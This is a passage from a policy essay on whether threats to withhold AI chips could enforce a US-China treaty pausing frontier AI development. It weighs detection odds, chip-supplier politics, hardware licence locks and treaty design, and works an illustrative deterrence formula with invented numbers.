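The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not bar an accused member from voting on its own case. Even an inspection of a suspected site needs consensus. The Council could therefore use the formal procedure to punish Brazil or France, but could hardly use it against China or the United States.

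However, a technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and either Council member can veto that body's decisions. Read literally, this lets the United States stop deliveries to China without proving a violation, and lets China stop deliveries to American data centres. The veto could therefore work as a sanction, although the commentary on the draft does not present it as one.

The draft uses chip supply mainly to persuade states to join. By default, it would allow chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. In a later post, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter even states that stayed outside. Joining would restore a supply that China has largely lost, which would give other members some of the leverage they need to enforce the agreement. But that leverage depends on Beijing wanting the chips, and it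 is now turning most of them away.

Two newer works discuss other threats. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade until China agrees to a mutual deal. The United States would make this threat before the agreement, in order to obtain it.

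*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models agreements like Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In the model, a country that catches the other advancing in secret restarts its own development rather than withholding chips.

### When breaking the agreement pays

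A government that is tempted to break an agreement can compare what it would gain with what it should expect to lose. Let d be the chance that the others detect the breach, and k the chance that they then carry out the threat. Let L be the total loss from a cutoff, which is the yearly loss multiplied by the years until the violator finds substitutes. The threat deters the breach if

d × k × L > gain.

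In this example the gain is 30 and the yearly loss is 20. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of detection | Chance of a cutoff if detected | Years until substitution | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 3 | 21 | No |
| 70% | 90% | 3 | 37.8 | Yes |
| 70% | 90% | 1.5 | 18.9 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 30 | No, the two are equal |

If the violator needs three years to find substitutes, the chance of a cutoff has to be above 71 per cent. Senders in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample imposed sanctions after only 58 per cent of refusals, which would make the expected loss about 24. If the violator needs only 18 months, even perfect detection and a certain cutoff are not enough. The suppliers would then do better to slow its search for substitutes than to make their threat more believable.

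The loss also ends if the suppliers relent. If they restored supply after 14 weeks, roughly the time the US government took to reverse its ban on the H20 chip, the expected loss in the table's second row would fall from 37.8 to about 3.

The formula assumes that a country that keeps the agreement also keeps its chips. Suppose instead that a compliant country faces a 20 per cent chance of a three-year cutoff, because inspectors might make a mistake or a supplier might want leverage in a trade dispute. Its expected loss is then 12. Breaking the agreement raises that to 37.8, an increase of only 25.8, which is less than the country gains from the breach. In this example, a 13 per cent risk of an undeserved cutoff is enough to make the threat fail as a deterrent. This quantifies the argument by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro that assurances matter as much as threats.

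A cutoff can also reduce the gain from breaking the agreement, but only if the violator still needs more chips to finish what it started. The threat in the table's third row fails, but it would work if the cutoff destroyed about 59 per cent of the gain, so reducing the gain can make up for a short cutoff.

### Detecting a breach and naming the violator

Statistical research on sanctions tells us almost nothing about detecting violations, because the datasets include only disputes in which the sender already had a complaint. Case histories are more helpful. The United States needed an informant to end Taiwan's nuclear programme, and it discovered that ZTE's letters were false only by asking for pay records.

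For AI, the chance of detection depends on what the violator does. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 370. This falling need for chips is their main reason for restricting research as well. But a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers would be harder to find than any data centre.

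Technical plans can make detection look easier than it would be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses chip tracking, inspections and export controls as means of detection, but sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A seal on a chip is useless if the host government keeps inspectors out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing export controls rely on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip and whether it has gone to a third country, but provide no means of doing either.

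The other members then have to decide who is responsible. A company in one country could train a model on chips in another, operated by an employee in a third. The draft treaty holds each state responsible for what happens in its jurisdiction, so all three would be in breach. Members could therefore punish a government for something a company hid from it. The draft partly deals with this by requiring a government that discovers an illegal training run to report and stop it.

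A sensible threat would therefore depend on what the government does after the others tell it about the run. This resembles the episodes in the sanctions data, in which the target knows it has been accused and can still comply. The finding that clear demands help should apply fairly well here, because "stop this training run" is about as clear as a demand can be, though "stop this line of research" is much less clear.

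### Cutting off supply

Once the members agree on what happened, someone has to order the cutoff. The research on credibility does not settle much here, because so few recorded threats would have cost the sender a lot, but the record of backing down is easier to apply. In *A Strategy of Extraction*, Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts that President Trump first asked for 20 per cent of the revenue from chip sales to China and settled for 15 after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive. In her subtitle, she describes deal-making as displacing American technology policy. A government that watched this negotiation could reasonably expect to bargain its way out of a cutoff.

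Officials also have to enforce the order on firms, and here the sanctions findings apply almost unchanged. Bapat and Kwon's model predicts weak enforcement when a sender's firms have a lot to lose, and a recent case seems to fit. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export-control bureau, and that Megaspeed's listing then stalled for months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other firms on 23 November, after the reports came out.

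An AI agreement might improve on this, because foreign inspectors would watch the suppliers as well as the buyers, but it would not remove the commercial pressure.

### The violator's response

A sanctioned state can comply, hold out, retaliate or look for substitutes, and the last of these matters most here. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States strictly enforced its controls, closed off smuggling and remote access, and stopped licensing the H200, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's own chip production grew slowly, and 5 if it grew quickly. By then, how long China's loss of computing capacity lasted would depend more on Chinese factories than on American enforcement.

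Few other countries could build a chip industry. Their best hope would be another seller, but under an agreement between Washington and Beijing, neither would be free to sell to them. Threats to withhold chips would then have the advantage that, in Coe's view, American threats over nuclear programs had when the Soviet Union also opposed new nuclear powers.

A violator could also leave the agreement. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that wanted to leave to build more powerful AI is unlikely to do this voluntarily. The commentary acknowledges this problem and notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

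### Restoring supply

A violator that complies will want to buy chips again, but the draft's article on sanctions sets no conditions for lifting them. By contrast, the draft requires a state that bombs a data centre to publish the conditions on which it will stop, and to stop when the coalition certifies that the banned activity has ended. Since ordinary chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, a state that returned to compliance could argue that it was entitled to buy again, but either Council member could still veto the deliveries.

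Audience costs would do little to make a promise to resume chip sales to a recent violator credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. The promise to resume sales would be of that kind. Voters probably would not punish a president for keeping a cutoff in place, though they might punish one for failing to impose it.

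### Treaty designs that could make the threat more believable

A treaty can define in advance what triggers the penalty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust between the two countries. A number such as 10²⁴ operations is harder to dispute than a phrase like "dangerous AI". But with any fixed number, a developer also knows how far it can go. Nvidia, for example, redesigned its chips to fall just under American export thresholds. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, if delay would be dangerous. This helps prevent evasion but makes the trigger less predictable.

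Another option is to make suspension automatic, so that deliveries stop after an adverse finding unless the members vote to continue them. As with the snapback procedure for Iran, members would have to agree to prevent the penalty rather than to impose it, and leaders would not have to choose the cutoff in the middle of a crisis. But a false alarm would do more harm, because it would cut off an innocent country before anyone had weighed the evidence. A short delay for review would reduce that risk. Automatic rules also work only if governments keep obeying them, and Congress allowed a waiver of its own rule for Pakistan.

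Suppliers could also deliver chips in small instalments, each released after a clean inspection. This prevents the country from building up a stockpile before a breach, and means it risks losing the next delivery at every inspection. But it would keep the chips it has already installed. If chips last four years and the country normally replaces a quarter of them each year, it would still have three quarters after a year without deliveries. A government that has to wait for a rival's approval every few months also has a strong reason to develop its own chips, and if it succeeds, the threat loses its force.

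Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which new chips have hardware locks and stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A cutoff would take effect within weeks instead of years. They also suggest killswitches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips. These controls have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that similar secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, and older chips would need refitting. A government would also be giving a rival the power to switch off hospitals' and banks' AI systems along with an illegal training run. Expiring licences seem preferable to killswitches because they allow a mistaken shutdown to be reversed.

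States could pay deposits that they would forfeit if they broke the agreement. In the table's third row, a deposit of about 18 would be enough to restore deterrence, if the others confiscated it whenever they cut off chips. That is nearly as much as the country would lose from a year without chips. ZTE's escrow account shows that this can work with a company. Deposits from states face what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. If powerful AI brought enormous economic growth, a sum that looks huge today could look trivial to a country that had broken the agreement and obtained that AI. The deposit would have to grow as breaking the agreement became more tempting, and each side would have to trust whoever held it.

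Several supplier states could also license chips jointly. O'Keefe expects the group he proposes to resemble CoCom at first, with procedures that keep its most powerful members from acting alone. If every supplier must approve each sale, one member can keep a cutoff in place by withholding approval. That makes the threat of a cutoff more credible but a promise to end it less credible. One compromise would let any member start a suspension for a few months but require a wider vote to extend it.

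*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom for current controls on China and, as its title suggests, regards today's task as harder. An AI agreement would add a further complication, because China would be a member, whereas CoCom's targets were not. If China had a vote on licences, it could delay other members' chips until its own were approved. If it had no vote, the agreement would look much like the export controls China already resents.

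### A great power as the target

Most of the evidence that threats work comes from targets that could not do much harm in return. This is especially true of the nuclear cases, where the countries that gave way relied on the United States for protection or trade. China doesn't rely on the United States for protection or minerals, makes chips of its own, and has used rare earths to win back concessions. Goldstein and Salib would address this by threatening to restrict a wider range of trade. That would increase China's losses, but also those of the United States.

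Threatening to withhold chips could be useful even if it does not work against China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted development, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A joint threat against that country could be very strong, because both of the leading chip-producing powers would enforce it. The chip threat could keep the rest of the world in compliance, while a different threat did the same for the United States and China, such as the prospect that each would resume development if the other cheated.

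### Security stakes

Sanction threats have worked poorly in security disputes, and the stakes in AI could be higher than in most of them. A government that believed AI would decide its survival might value the gain from a breach at 300 instead of 30, and then no plausible loss of chips would deter it.

Unlike ordinary sanctions, an agreement can change that calculation. Much of the value of cheating comes from getting ahead of a rival before the rival does the same, so a government gives up less by stopping if its rival has verifiably stopped too. It would also have less to gain from building superintelligence if it signed because it feared the technology would endanger it. Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign the MIRI draft until leaders take that danger seriously.

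This reply is weaker if a state's intentions change after it signs the agreement. A different government may be in power by the fifth year, when the state considers cheating. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can shift when its leaders change, and that having great power might change what those leaders want.

### Suppliers that break the agreement

The United States has the leading AI developers and chip designers. If it broke the agreement, no other country could withhold Nvidia's designs from it. In principle, Taiwan could stop making the chips, the Netherlands could stop servicing lithography machines, and South Korea could stop selling memory. But all three have close security ties to the United States, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan punishing it at China's request. Sanctions research offers little help here, because it covers few cases of small allies trying to coerce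 the power that protected them.

A threat that could be used against only one side would make the agreement harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept limits that the United States could enforce against it but that it could not enforce against the United States. Mutual hardware locks would be more even-handed if both countries trusted them, since they do not depend on who designed the chip. China could also threaten to withhold rare earths. In Gan's model, both countries already have the same kind of deterrent, because either can respond to cheating by resuming its own development, though the country that is behind needs more time for that response to have an effect.

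### A breach that pays off before the cutoff bites

A violator could move quickly with chips it already has. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours and could finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. A state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself before the Council takes up the case, and stopping deliveries would barely have reduced its stock of chips by the time the larger run ended.

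Crossing the threshold would not by itself be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it slightly below what developers had used for some leading models in 2025. The danger depends on how long a violator would need to reach something dangerous or decisive, and nobody knows how long that is.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how the time to respond to a violation could shrink during a pause. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch a rival that has stopped. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so two years later the same work would take only 5.7 months. Gan calculates that once the time to respond falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth. That happens in month 19 of a pause that Plan A would keep up for five years. Halving the cost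 of monitoring would delay that point to about month 32, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures describe one scenario with assumed payoffs, so the exact dates matter less than the fact that the time to respond keeps shrinking.

The draft treaty could address this by letting the Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. In Gan's model, growth in computing capacity shortens the time to respond, so a cap should slow the decline. Limiting chip supply for everyone throughout the pause may therefore do more good than withholding chips as a punishment afterwards.

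A late penalty can still deter a violator that will be vulnerable to it when it comes. A state that gained a few months' lead in AI would still want chips the following year. The penalty would be irrelevant only if the lead were so large that other states no longer dared to impose it, and Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI could provide such a lead. But a government might break the agreement because it believed that AI could. A threat to stop future deliveries would be too slow against such a government, and the other members would need inspectors who could stop the run or chips whose licences were about to expire.
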